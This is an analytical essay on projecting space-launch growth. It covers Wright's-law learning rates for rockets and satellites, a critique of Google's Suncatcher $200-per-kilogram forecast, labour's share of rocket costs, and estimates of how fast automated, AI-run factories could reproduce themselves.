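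Raptor's early growth would have been an equally unreliable guide. Had production kept doubling every 18 months after late 2022, SpaceX would be building more than six engines a day by late 2026. A complete Starship has 39 engines, so the five test flights in 2025 could have used at most 195, or about one every two days, even if every engine had been new. SpaceX may have built more than it flew, but there is no sign of such rapid growth in the flights. Falcon launches may also be levelling off. Stephanie Bednarek, a SpaceX vice president quoted by Foust, expected them to peak in 2025 and 2026, and SpaceX expects the number of Falcon 9 launches to fall as Starship takes over.

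### When to use each rate

A single company's growth rate is the better input for projecting a plan that one actor could carry out or copy. An AI-run company with SpaceX's designs and enough money wouldn't be held back by the slow growth of state-owned launchers, many of which have never tried to expand this way. The growth rate of upper-stage production is probably the most relevant, since it measures how fast a company has expanded a rocket hardware production line without help from reuse.

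Copying the plan would still require similar resources. SpaceX's capital spending on rockets and Starlink doubled from $4.0 billion in 2023 to $8.0 billion in 2025, although part of that paid for preparations for Starship. A firm can also grow by hiring from other companies and buying from existing suppliers, but this becomes harder as it comes to dominate its industry.

The industry's growth rate is better for forecasting the world's total launches, or when all firms face the same limits, such as launch permits or demand for satellites. It is also safer when nobody can tell which firm will lead.

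A company's growth rate has to be applied to that company's output, and the industry's rate to the industry's output. In the earlier example, the leader starts at 20 and everyone else at 80. If each keeps its growth rate for ten years, the total reaches about 2,280. Applying the leader's 60 percent to the whole industry gives 11,000, while holding the industry's initial 12 percent constant gives 310. When firms' growth rates differ widely, projecting each firm separately and adding the results avoids both errors.

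The choice matters much less now that SpaceX accounts for 82 percent of the world total. If SpaceX continues its 2025 growth for ten years and everyone else does not grow, the total in 2035 is about 32,000 tonnes. Applying SpaceX's rate to the whole world gives 38,000 tonnes, and applying the industry's rate gives 25,000. The highest and lowest projections are 0.6 of a doubling apart, whereas changing the first year of the launch data from 2016 to 2019 moved the 2035 projection by more than a full doubling.

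## Using learning rates for rockets and satellites

The steeper trends in launched mass can continue only if rockets and satellites become much cheaper. Analysts usually project such savings with Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that the average cost of an aircraft fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled:

cost = first cost × (cumulative output)^(−*b*)

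The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles, is 1 − 2^(−*b*).

Suppose a factory's 100th satellite costs $1 million, its 200th $830,000, its 400th $620,000 and its 800th $520,000. Taking logarithms of cost and cumulative output turns Wright's law into a straight line with slope −*b*. The least-squares formula used earlier for launched mass then gives *b* = 0.325. Since 2^(−0.325) is 0.80, the learning rate is 20 percent.

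Cost estimators often quote the share of cost that remains after a doubling, so an 85 percent curve in *Learning Rate Sensitivity Model* (Brown and Anderson, 2018) means a learning rate of 15 percent. The paper applies the law to the average cost of all units so far, as Wright did, whereas other estimators apply it to the cost of the latest unit. With *b* at 0.32, the latest unit in a long production run costs about a third less than the average unit, so mixing up the two versions can badly distort an estimate.

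### Measured and assumed rates

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) has the broadest measurement, covering 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025. For each rocket, it estimates the production cost, excluding development, and converts the payload capacity to a low-orbit equivalent. It then compares each year's average cost per kilogram with the total payload capacity launched up to that point.

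Google's Project Suncatcher, a proposal for data centres in orbit, uses SpaceX's prices instead. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) fitted Wright's law to those prices from Falcon 1, SpaceX's first rocket, to Falcon Heavy, its largest before Starship. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) couldn't observe launch costs, so in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* they assumed a learning rate from NASA's figures for aerospace.

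| Source | What it covers | Period | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terzi and Nicoli | Launch cost per kilogram, worldwide | 1960–2025 | 21% |
| Terzi and Nicoli | The same, during the Cold War | 1960–1989 | 17% |
| Terzi and Nicoli | The same, after the Cold War | 1989–2025 | 44% |
| Terzi and Nicoli | Launch cost within one rocket family | 1960–2025 | about 6% (8% since the Cold War) |
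| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | SpaceX's price per kilogram | Falcon 1 to Falcon Heavy | about 20% (18–24%) |
| Su and colleagues | Cost of American government launches | 2002–2023 | 15% (assumed) |
| Brown and Anderson | Satellites, from a 1994 guideline | – | 5% for 1–10 units, 10% for 11–50, 15% for 50 or more |

The guideline for satellites predates their mass production. In 2018, Brown and Anderson still called production runs of hundreds of spacecraft unprecedented, but SpaceX has since launched thousands. For comparison, they cite a survey of more than 100 manufacturing processes in which the most common learning rate was about 19 percent. The highest was 46 percent, and the lowest was for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, whose cost rose by 8 percent with each doubling of cumulative output.

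Small differences in the learning rate matter over long production runs. In Brown and Anderson's example, a programme to build and launch 500 satellites costs $14.4 billion at a 10 percent learning rate, $8.7 billion at 15 percent and $5.6 billion at 20 percent. Their model assumes no learning for the rockets.

### Google's projection of $200 per kilogram

The Suncatcher preprint, which Google published in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, projects that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035. Its learning curve starts at Falcon Heavy's entry into service, when the price was about $1,800 per kilogram and SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes of payload in total. Launching another 370,000 tonnes would multiply that total by 926, which is 9.9 doublings. At a 20 percent learning rate, the price would fall to 1,800 × 0.8^9.9, or about $200.

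That requires roughly 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tonnes each, or 180 a year, which is above the current regulatory cap of 145. It is also more mass than the whole world would launch if the 2019–2025 trend continued, which is about 250,000 tonnes from 2026 to 2035. But this shortfall would not raise the price much, since the curve gives about $230 at 250,000 tonnes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues still get $300 with only 104,000 tonnes.

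The learning rate and the starting point matter more. With 370,000 tonnes launched, an 18 percent learning rate gives about $255 per kilogram and a 24 percent rate about $120. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that the tonnage needed depends heavily on the starting point, and Falcon Heavy's later price illustrates this. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes by March 2026, 4.2 doublings beyond the start of the curve, so on that curve Falcon Heavy's price should have fallen to about $700 per kilogram. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an analysis of orbital data-centre costs, gives the advertised price as $97 million for up to 63.8 tonnes, or $1,520 per kilogram. The price has therefore fallen by about 4 percent per doubling since Falcon Heavy's introduction.

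If the curve restarts from $1,520 and 7,400 tonnes with the same 20 percent learning rate, it doesn't reach $200 until about four million tonnes. At 200 tonnes per flight, that would take 20,000 flights instead of 1,800.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defend their starting point by arguing that a new rocket's introductory price probably reflects its underlying economics. SpaceX's costs may well have kept falling while its prices stayed high, but public prices can't show whether they did. The preprint cites estimates of the company's profit margin as high as 75 percent. The learning curve is better evidence that $200 is possible than that customers will pay that price in 2035.

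The preprint's separate estimate, based on Starship's planned design, is more persuasive. It puts SpaceX's cost at no more than about $60 per kilogram if the main components fly ten times each, and the price would stay below $250 per kilogram even with a 75 percent margin. This estimate depends on whether reuse works rather than on how many tonnes SpaceX has launched.

### Why the estimates differ

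Prices can rise while costs fall. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes a study of 88 uncrewed missions from 1996 to 2024. The amount NASA paid per kilogram rose by 2.8 percent a year, after adjusting for inflation and differences between missions.

Competition can also move prices without any change in manufacturing. SpaceX won a US Air Force contract by bidding 40 percent less than United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. United Launch Alliance then cut its prices by as much as a third, according to Su and colleagues. A learning curve fitted to those prices would include the cut as learning. SpaceX now carries most of the world's payload mass, so it could keep its savings instead of lowering prices, and the curve would then understate learning.

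The learning rate also depends on the choice of unit. If a company replaces a rocket with one that costs twice as much and carries four times the payload, its cost per rocket doubles while its cost per kilogram halves. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attribute much of Falcon Heavy's price advantage to its size. Not every customer pays the per-kilogram price obtained by dividing the advertised price by maximum payload. SpaceX charges small customers $7,000 for each extra kilogram on a shared flight, according to *The $200/kg Threshold*.

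Reusing rockets cuts costs in a step, which a smooth learning curve describes poorly. Forethought assumes that a Starship always costs $90 million to build, so its estimates include no manufacturing learning. The estimated cost per kilogram still falls from about $475 when SpaceX throws the whole rocket away to $228 when it flies each booster ten times, and to $93 when it flies both stages ten times. At a 20 percent learning rate, cutting costs that much would take more than seven doublings of cumulative output. Each extra flight saves less than the one before, and the cost falls to $51 at 25 flights and $19 at 100.

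Average launch costs also fell because customers switched to cheaper rockets. Terzi and Nicoli separated these savings from savings within each rocket family. Before 1995, switching accounted for the entire fall in average cost, while costs within families rose. After 1995, both lowered the average, but switching contributed more. SpaceX is now so dominant that much of the gain from switching to Falcon has already happened. Further savings from switching would require a new, cheaper rocket, such as Starship.

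Few of these data points are independent. The SpaceX price curve jumps at Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy, so three rockets largely determine its slope. Even 4,405 launches give only 66 yearly averages, and both cost and cumulative output have strong trends. A time trend in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year explains 74 percent of the variation in Terzi and Nicoli's full data, compared with 79 percent for Wright's law. If cost falls steadily for any reason while output grows exponentially, the data will fit Wright's law even if experience caused none of the savings.

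### What a learning rate adds to growth

Let *Q* be cumulative output, *S* annual spending and *a* the first cost. The amount a buyer gets each year is spending divided by unit cost:

d*Q*/d*t* = *S* / (*a* × *Q*^(−*b*)) = (*S* / *a*) × *Q*^*b*

If spending is constant, the solution after the early years is:

*Q* ∝ *t*^(1/(1−*b*))

At a 20 percent learning rate, *b* is 0.32 and cumulative output grows as *t*^1.47. Annual output grows as *t*^0.47, so each doubling takes longer than the last. It doubles from its year 1 level by about year 4, again by year 19 and a third time around year 80.

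If spending instead grows at a continuous rate *g*, cumulative and annual output both eventually grow at *g* / (1 − *b*). With a 20 percent learning rate, output therefore grows about 1.5 times as fast as spending.

| Learning rate | *b* | Output growth relative to spending growth | Output doubling time if spending doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 years |
| 5% | 0.07 | 1.08 | 2.8 years |
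| 10% | 0.15 | 1.18 | 2.5 years |
| 15% | 0.23 | 1.31 | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.47 | 2.0 years |
| 30% | 0.51 | 2.06 | 1.5 years |
| 44% | 0.84 | 6.12 | 0.5 years |

Learning speeds up the growth that spending drives, but a learning rate alone doesn't determine how fast output doubles. At a 20 percent learning rate, output could double every two years, every twenty years or ever more slowly, depending on how spending changes.

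SpaceX's recent growth doesn't show the expected boost from learning. Its capital spending on rockets and Starlink doubled in the two years to 2025, so with a 20 percent learning rate its tonnage would have doubled every 1.4 years, but it actually doubled every 2.3 years. The comparison is rough, because capital spending is only part of the cost and some of it went into Starship.

The formula breaks down at very high learning rates. At 50 percent, *b* equals 1 and each doubling of cumulative output costs the same as the one before, so constant spending would produce exponential growth. Above 50 percent, each doubling costs less than the last, and the formula gives infinite output in finite time.

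Terzi and Nicoli's central forecast implies a learning rate above that threshold. They expect the average cost to fall from $3,868 per kilogram in 2025 to about $300 in 2040 (more precisely $273, according to the University of Cambridge, 2026), while payload grows by 13.3 percent a year. If cumulative payload grows at the same rate, it rises only 6.5-fold, or 2.7 doublings, so each doubling would have to cut costs by about 60 percent. The forecast uses a curve refitted to the years since 2010, when Falcon 9 appeared, which is much steeper than the headline rate of 21 percent. At 21 percent, the 2040 cost would be about $2,000.

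A steep learning curve may reasonably summarize a few years in which reusable rockets replace disposable ones. Terzi and Nicoli consider their forecasts conservative, because the same method applied to data up to 2015 tended to overestimate later costs. But the curve can't stay that steep for forty doublings.

Even a 20 percent learning rate can't hold for forty doublings, because it would cut costs by a factor of 7,500, from today's $1,520 per kilogram to about 20 cents. Forethought estimates that propellant and ground operations alone cost $10–13 per kilogram. Reaching that floor would let a fixed budget launch 120 to 150 times as much each year, or about seven doublings. Automation might make propellant cheaper and add a few more doublings, but once costs stop falling, tonnage can grow only as fast as spending.

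### Whether the curve would survive AI

Wright's law treats cumulative output as the source of cost savings. If the savings do come from building and flying hardware, AI would still have to build and fly it to get them. If they come mostly from research, AI could find many of them before production expands, and costs would fall much sooner than the learning curve predicts.

Estimators usually expect less learning in automated factories because they assume workers do most of the learning and machines repeat the same steps. Brown and Anderson doubt that this always holds, since people can reprogram machines, and they suggest that machine learning might break the pattern. Human workforces also lose know-how over time, and automation could prevent some of that loss. Su and colleagues assume that a rocket maker loses about half its know-how in a year without sales. An AI workforce with good records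 might lose far less, and every new factory could start with the knowledge of the best existing one.

Building more of the same rocket has cut costs by 6 to 8 percent per doubling, compared with 21 percent for the whole industry. This suggests that repetition explains only part of the historical savings. The gap doesn't directly measure the contribution of research, because a doubling for one rocket family isn't the same as a doubling for the world. New designs account for much of the rest of the savings, and AI could produce designs without first launching thousands of tonnes.

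Designs still need testing, and some experience is hard to get without flying. Starship had made 13 test flights by September 2026 without demonstrating routine recovery and reuse of both stages, according to *The $200/kg Threshold*. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem. Reliability also depends on practice. Su and colleagues find that doubling a rocket family's launches over the previous two years removes about a third of its failures. Better simulation could reduce the number of flights needed, but a fault that appears once in 100 flights may not show up in ten.

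Adding accumulated research, *R*, to Wright's law shows how much the answer could matter:

cost = first cost × *Q*^(−*b*) × *R*^(−*d*)

Here *d* measures how strongly research lowers cost. If research grows at rate *r*, output grows at (*g* + *d* × *r*) / (1 − *b*). Suppose building alone gives a 7 percent learning rate, so *b* is 0.10. Suppose also that research grew in step with output and so accounts for the rest of a historical 20 percent learning rate. Then *d* is 0.22.

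If spending doubled every three years, output would double every 2.0 years on the historical curve, or every 2.7 years if research stopped. If AI made accumulated research double every year, output would double every 1.6 years with the same spending growth. With constant spending, that research growth would double annual output about every four years, until costs reached the minimum set by propellant and operations about 30 years later.

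## Finding how much labour goes into rockets and satellites

Learning lowers costs gradually, but automation could remove most of the wage bill at once. How much that would save depends on labour's share of cost, which ranges from a quarter to nearly two-thirds across the three usual measures.

### Three measures of labour's share

The simplest measure divides a factory's payroll by its revenue. American statistics split rocket makers among three industry codes, which all combine space vehicles with guided missiles. The table's figures for them come from three undated pages on Mewayz, an unofficial data site: *NAICS 336414*, *NAICS 336415* and *NAICS 336419*. The last row covers the whole American space economy, including satellite television and internet services. It uses 2023 estimates by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP, as reported in New Space Economy's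 *Space Manufacturing Measurement and the Hidden Output of the Space Economy* (2026).

| Industry | Workers | Payroll | Revenue | Payroll / revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and space vehicles | 36,107 | $5.2 billion | $19.5 billion | 27% | $540,000 |
| Their propulsion units | 36,373 | $4.6 billion | $19.9 billion | 23% | $546,000 |
| Their other parts | 6,951 | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | 30% | $358,000 |
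| All three | 79,431 | $10.6 billion | $41.9 billion | 25% | $527,000 |
| US space economy, 2023 | 373,000 (private) | $57.9 billion (with benefits) | $240.9 billion | 24% | $646,000 |

Payroll understates what employers pay for labour because it excludes supplements such as pensions and health insurance. The U.S. Census Bureau's survey of manufacturers recorded these separately, according to the Bureau's *ASM Methodology*. If supplements add a quarter to payroll, labour's share of rocket makers' revenue rises from 25 to 32 percent.

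The next measure divides payroll by value added, which is roughly revenue minus the cost of bought materials and parts. The Federal Reserve's *Source and Description Tables* (2025) list value added in the three rocket and missile industries as $17.2 billion in 2022, so payroll is 62 percent of value added. The ratio is usable only for the three industries combined. For missiles and space vehicles alone, payroll would exceed the $4.3 billion of value added, probably because the two sources assign factories to industries differently.

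Private workers' pay was about 41 percent of the whole space economy's GDP in 2023. The 2022 ratio, calculated from Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024) figures, was also 41 percent. Both ratios understate labour's share because the GDP figure includes government agencies, while the pay figure leaves out their workers.

The broadest measure includes the people who work for suppliers:

total labour share = own labour share + (share of revenue spent on inputs × suppliers' total labour share)

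Suppliers' total labour share includes the labour of their own suppliers, back to the mines. Value added is 41 percent of rocket makers' revenue, so bought inputs are about 59 percent. (The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Manufactures* implies that bought inputs were 66 percent for all American transport equipment in 2021.) If 55 percent of what suppliers receive ends up as pay, which is close to labour's share of the American economy, the total is 0.25 + 0.59 × 0.55, or 57 percent. With supplements it is 64 percent. A round figure of 60 percent is reasonable, but the data are rough.

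The amount of labour is even less certain for satellites. The missile and space vehicle industry excludes them, according to First Research's *Guided Missile & Space Vehicle Manufacturing Industry Profile*, and official statistics put communications satellites under electronics. According to New Space Economy, space manufacturing made up 6.4 percent of GDP from American computer and electronics manufacturing in 2022, and 7.5 percent of GDP from transport equipment other than motor vehicles. Applying the 7.5 percent to the Federal Reserve's figure of $139 billion for such transport equipment gives about $10.5 billion. This is well below the rocket makers' $17.2 billion, so missiles probably make up more than a third of the rocket makers' figures.

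### Output per worker at SpaceX

SpaceX had over 22,000 full-time employees at the end of March 2026, including those in its AI business. Dividing its 2025 output by that number gives about 100 kg of payload in orbit per employee and one launch for every 133 employees. Its factory in Redmond, Washington, averaged about 70 Starlink satellites a week from December 2025 to April 2026. At that rate, SpaceX builds one satellite a year for every six employees. Output per rocket or satellite worker must be higher, since many employees work on AI or serve internet customers.

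SpaceX's revenue per employee, about $850,000, is less informative because most of the revenue comes from internet subscriptions. If SpaceX paid the average wage of the three industries in the table, $133,000, its payroll would be about 16 percent of revenue. SpaceX makes about 80 percent of Starship in-house, so its payroll includes wages that other rocket makers pay through suppliers.

Company accounts can also understate labour. The cost of providing Starlink and SpaceX's other connectivity services rose by $1,153 million in 2025. Depreciation, mostly on satellites and their launches, accounted for $827 million of the increase, and employee pay for only $12 million. But much of that depreciation comes from what was paid earlier to the people who built and launched the satellites.

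### Which jobs machines already do

Machines already do much of the work in some of the industry's jobs and little in others. SpaceX's filing is the best evidence for 2025 and 2026, but it was written to sell shares and has more detail on plans than on how much work is automated.

Research and development made up 63 percent of the costs of SpaceX's Space division in 2025, more than launching rockets for customers. But when that spending rose by $1,169 million, $779 million of the increase went on production and only $185 million on engineering. Even if AI did all the engineering, SpaceX would still have to pay to build and fly test vehicles. The clearest sign of AI entering this work is SpaceX's agreement in April 2026 to provide computing power to Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, in return for data and technical help. But writing software is different from designing an engine, where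 errors may appear only on a test stand.

Machining is probably the most automated work. Computer-controlled machines have cut metal parts for decades, and people mostly set them up, load them and deal with faults. General-purpose robots could take over the loading without any change to the machines.

Assembly is harder to automate because volumes are low and designs keep changing. Seventy satellites a week is a lot for the space industry, but a large car factory builds more cars than that in an hour or two. Programming a robot for one task is worthwhile when it repeats the task hundreds of thousands of times. SpaceX's working method is to automate last, after engineers have questioned the requirements, removed parts, and simplified and sped up the process. Robots that could learn a new task in hours would remove much of the reason to delay automation. SpaceX plans to help make chips for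 Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, but that is weak evidence that such robots could assemble satellites.

Inspection and testing combine automatic measurement with human judgement. SpaceX tests new engines and re-examines flown ones at its site in McGregor, Texas, which has 15 specialized stands. Sensors record the firings, and AI could plausibly interpret most of the data, but people still have to mount engines, trace faults and decide what to do about unexpected readings.

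Flying rockets and spacecraft takes few people. Falcon boosters have landed themselves more than 570 times, Dragon capsules dock with the space station automatically, and Starlink satellites steer themselves away from collisions. Most of the remaining labour is on the ground and at sea, where crews recover and refurbish boosters and the nose-cone halves that protect payloads.

Automating management would produce the smallest direct saving. Selling, general and administrative expenses, which cover more than management, were only about 7 percent of costs in both the Space and Connectivity divisions. SpaceX expects Macrohard, a joint AI project with Tesla, to automate routine office work, but the cost of a rocket would barely change even if the project fully succeeded.

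So far, reuse has cut SpaceX's rocket costs more than automation has. The Space division's cost of revenue fell by 12 percent in 2025 while Falcon launches rose from 134 to 165. SpaceX attributes most of the fall to lower depreciation as boosters flew more often. The fall was also slightly larger because SpaceX charges Starlink launches to its Connectivity division.

### The most that cheap labour could save

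Binder estimates that robots and computing could replace a worker for about 8 percent of the wage. If *L* is labour's share of cost and nothing else changes, the new unit cost, as a fraction of the old one, is:

(1 − *L*) + 0.08 × *L*

If labour is 60 percent of the original cost, the new cost is 0.40 + 0.048, or about 45 percent of the original. The same budget then buys 2.2 times as much hardware, slightly more than one doubling.

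| Labour's share of cost | Unit cost after automation | Hardware from the same budget | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 77% | 1.3 times as much | 0.4 |
| 41% | 62% | 1.6 times | 0.7 |
| 60% | 45% | 2.2 times | 1.2 |
| 75% | 31% | 3.2 times | 1.7 |

If a rocket maker automated but its suppliers did not, it would get roughly the result in the top row, because the suppliers would still be paying people. Getting the result in the 60 percent row requires automation throughout the supply chain.

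The price of robots has little effect on the result. Free robots would raise the gain from 1.2 doublings to 1.3, and robots costing 20 percent of the wage would lower it to 0.9. The remaining 40 percent of cost matters more. It is largely profit, interest, rent and depreciation, and some of it would fall later as automated factories made cheaper machinery.

Adding this saving to a full historical learning rate would count some gains twice, because some past cost reductions came from workers needing fewer hours per unit. After automation, labour would be only 11 percent of the lower cost, so further savings would have to come mainly from materials, equipment and design.

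### Running existing plants around the clock

Robots could also raise output by working nights and weekends. If maintenance takes a tenth of the 168 hours in a week, 151 are left for work, which is 3.8 times as many as a single 40-hour shift.

| Present working week | Possible increase in output | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| One shift, 40 hours | 3.8 times | 1.9 |
| Two shifts, 80 hours | 1.9 times | 0.9 |
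| Three shifts on weekdays, 120 hours | 1.3 times | 0.3 |

These are upper limits because they assume that suppliers can deliver more parts, machines work as fast as before, and every stage of production has idle hours. If an engine test stand already runs all night, for example, longer hours elsewhere will not increase the number of tested engines.

On a fixed budget, output can rise only by the smaller of the gains from the cost saving and the extra hours, so the two do not add up to two doublings. For a plant that now runs two shifts, automation would let the same budget pay for 2.2 times as much output, but the plant could make only 1.9 times as much.

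Longer hours lower unit cost further by spreading the cost of the plant over more products. If buildings and machines make up half of the non-labour cost, and doubling output halves their cost per unit, total cost falls from 45 to 35 percent of its original level. That brings the saving to about 1.5 doublings, although machines that run all night also wear out sooner.

### Why removing labour doesn't set the growth rate

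Removing labour cuts costs once, but lasting growth still depends on how quickly an industry can copy its factories. If two equally large rocket industries each cut costs by 55 percent, but one doubles its factories every year and the other every five years, the first will have about 250 times the second's capacity after ten years.

Labour still matters because a shortage of workers can stop growth unless automation removes the need for them. The three industries in the first table employ about 79,000 people. At the present output per worker, doubling their output eleven times would require 163 million workers, nearly the entire American workforce. Launching a billion tonnes a year at SpaceX's present output per employee would take about 10 billion people.

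But automation has to remove nearly all of the labour for output to keep doubling. If people still do 5 percent of the work, the same workforce supports 20 times as much output, which allows only 4.3 more doublings before workers run short again. A few jobs that make up little of the estimated cost, such as tracing faults or approving a launch, could eventually limit the whole industry.

### Testing, licences and curing times

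Some steps take time regardless of who does them. Adhesives and composite parts have to cure, and engineers need to run components long enough to find failures that develop slowly. Regulators also add delays. SpaceX notes that the Federal Aviation Administration generally licenses launches one at a time, and that changes to a vehicle, site or flight path usually need a new or modified licence. Some government customers also refuse boosters that have flown more than five times, although SpaceX has qualified its boosters for 40 flights.

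The steepest launch trend implies 500 Starships a year. If every ship came with a new booster, they would use 19,500 engines, or about 53 a day. McGregor's 15 stands would each have to test more than three engines a day, even if all of them could handle Starship's engines.

Long tests limit output only when test capacity is fixed, though. If a factory builds 70 satellites a week and each spends three weeks in testing, it needs space to test 210 at once. It can double production without shortening the test if it has space for 420. Once a design is stable and has a long record of results, engineers might test only a sample of engines, and regulators could approve a whole class of flights at once.

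Some delays are also avoidable. SpaceX brought the first part of its Colossus data centre online in 122 days, and says a new 100-megawatt site normally takes about two years. This comparison overstates the difference because SpaceX reused an existing factory building, but it still suggests that much of a normal schedule is not physically necessary.

Adding test stands does more to solve the problem of slow testing for satellites and engines than for factories that copy themselves. If a new factory needs three months of curing and testing before it can produce anything, that delay recurs in every generation. It would lengthen a five-year replication time by 5 percent, but a six-month one by 50 percent.

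## Estimating how fast automated factories could reproduce themselves

Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, so estimates of replication time start from the accounts of ordinary factories. In Forethought's May 2025 note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare what factories and robots produce with what they cost. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder traces every industry's purchases through the whole American economy. All three assume that AI can control machines as well as skilled people do, and they base their starting estimates on today's physical technology.

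### Comparing what a factory makes with what it costs

Davidson and Hadshar rely mainly on the ratio of physical capital to yearly value added. In 2022, American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, a ratio of 2.1 years.

Several adjustments bring this down to about a year. Building complex factories faster would cost only slightly more, since determined companies already finish them in under a year. The ratio also treats labour as free, although wages make up roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. Robots would probably cost less than people, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the remaining labour cost. Finally, they think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their evidence is that the best workers produce about twice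 as much as the average worker, and the best firms about three times as much as the average firm. Multiplying these gives a factor of six, which they consider too optimistic when new factories are hard to build quickly.

Better management accounts for most of the difference, since the estimate would stay near two years without it. The ratio also leaves out wear. If 8 percent of the capital wore out each year, the 2.1-year figure would rise to 2.5 years.

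Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much, and control by a highly capable AI would double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost roughly $30,000–150,000 to make. A robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

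Five months is too short for a doubling time, because the $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory. Companies now spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubles every year, they also have to build a new factory's worth of capacity every year, so the charge per robot rises tenfold. With a doubling time of *T* years, and with the factory charge making up a share *f* of the robot's present cost, the condition for robots to pay for their own expansion is:

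240,000 × *T* = 100,000 × (1 − *f* + 10*f* / *T*)

If the factory charge is 20 percent of the cost, *T* is 1.1 years. If it is the entire cost, *T* is 2.0 years, and Davidson and Hadshar think the penalty stops mattering at that point. They note that a factory now takes one or two years to build, so doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks. They settle on a doubling time of one to two years, then allow for halving it because AI could replace the human thinking that may make up half of a robot's cost. The result is again about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the other.

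The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, but it grew only as fast as people bought robots. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, still with human workers. They put the initial doubling time for self-reproducing robots "on the order of a year" in the main text, but at "a few years" at the end of the appendix. One year is best read as the middle of a range that extends to at least two.

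### Tracing purchases through the whole economy

Doubling the number of factories also requires twice as many mines, power stations and railways, which a ratio for manufacturing alone does not count. Input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, do include them. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used them in 1945 to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percent. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns.

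A small example shows how the tables yield a growth rate. Suppose an economy makes only materials and machines:

| Industry | Materials used up per unit made | Machines needed to make one unit a year |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0 | 2 |
| Machines | 0.5 | 1 |

To make *m* machines a year, the economy needs *m*/2 units of materials. Making those materials takes 2 × *m*/2 = *m* machines, and making the new machines takes another *m*. The total is 2*m*, so the economy can build half as many machines each year as it already has. If a tenth of its machines wear out each year, the stock grows at the example's Von Neumann growth rate of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.7 years.

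Reaching that rate requires the right mix of industries. With 100 machines, the best split is 50 in each industry. If 80 made materials and 20 made machines, most of the materials would pile up unused, and the stock of machines would initially grow by just 10 percent a year. Real economies start with a poor mix for growth, so they would need several years to approach their maximum rate.

For hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes one equation:

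*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists every industry's output. Per dollar of output, *A* gives the goods each industry uses up, *D* the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* the equipment it must own. A computer finds the growth rate *g* that is the same for every industry and leaves no output unused.

Binder applies this to 398 American industries, using 2017 tables, and adds robot-making and data centres. He also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which private companies rely on but don't own. The equipment data cover only about 70 broad industries, so a rocket-engine plant gets the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of its broad industry.

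### Growth rates for an automated American economy

The results depend heavily on how many hours the machines run. In the two-industry example, doubling the hours would halve the number of machines needed per unit of output and raise growth from 0.4 to 0.9 a year. Growth more than doubles because machines in this example wear out with age rather than use. If doubling the hours also doubled wear, growth would be 0.8. Binder also assumes that wear depends on age, and estimates that wear from use would lower his rates by only 0.02 to 0.09.

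The table gives his continuous growth rates for plants on their present schedules, in emergency use, and running all 168 hours of the week. Emergency use means staffing every plant day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes. Each row adds one cost to those above it.

| Included in the model | Present schedules | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
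| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining that needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If none of its output is consumed, the economy doubles in 1.2 years with factories in emergency use and in 9 months with factories running 168 hours a week. If people consume part of the output, the doubling times rise to about 2.2 years and 1.2 years. Binder expects robot-run factories to fall somewhere between these two levels of use, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but machines would still need to cool down.

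Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output today but 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix of output. Construction rises from 5 to 20 percent, and metal production from under 1 percent to 7 percent. Robots and data centres together account for only about 2 percent of that mix.

### The price of machine labour and the supply of chips

In this model, a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working nearly all the time, replaces about four people earning $70,000 each. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people. Together, the two cost about 15 cents for each dollar of yearly pay they replace. Binder's annual cost of 8 percent of the wage, used earlier to estimate the savings from automation, is about half the hardware's purchase price. That would be a very high annual charge today, but in the model the money spent on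 a robot could otherwise have doubled in about a year.

In Binder's model, raising the cost of robots and computing tenfold cuts growth in emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. The doubling time lengthens from 0.88 to 1.5 years, which adds 25 years over forty doublings. These results conflict with his later statement that a tenfold increase would not significantly affect growth.

The estimate for computing is especially uncertain. It uses a figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who suggested in 2020 that 10¹⁵ calculations a second might match a human brain. Carlsmith's range of plausible values spans a factor of 10,000.

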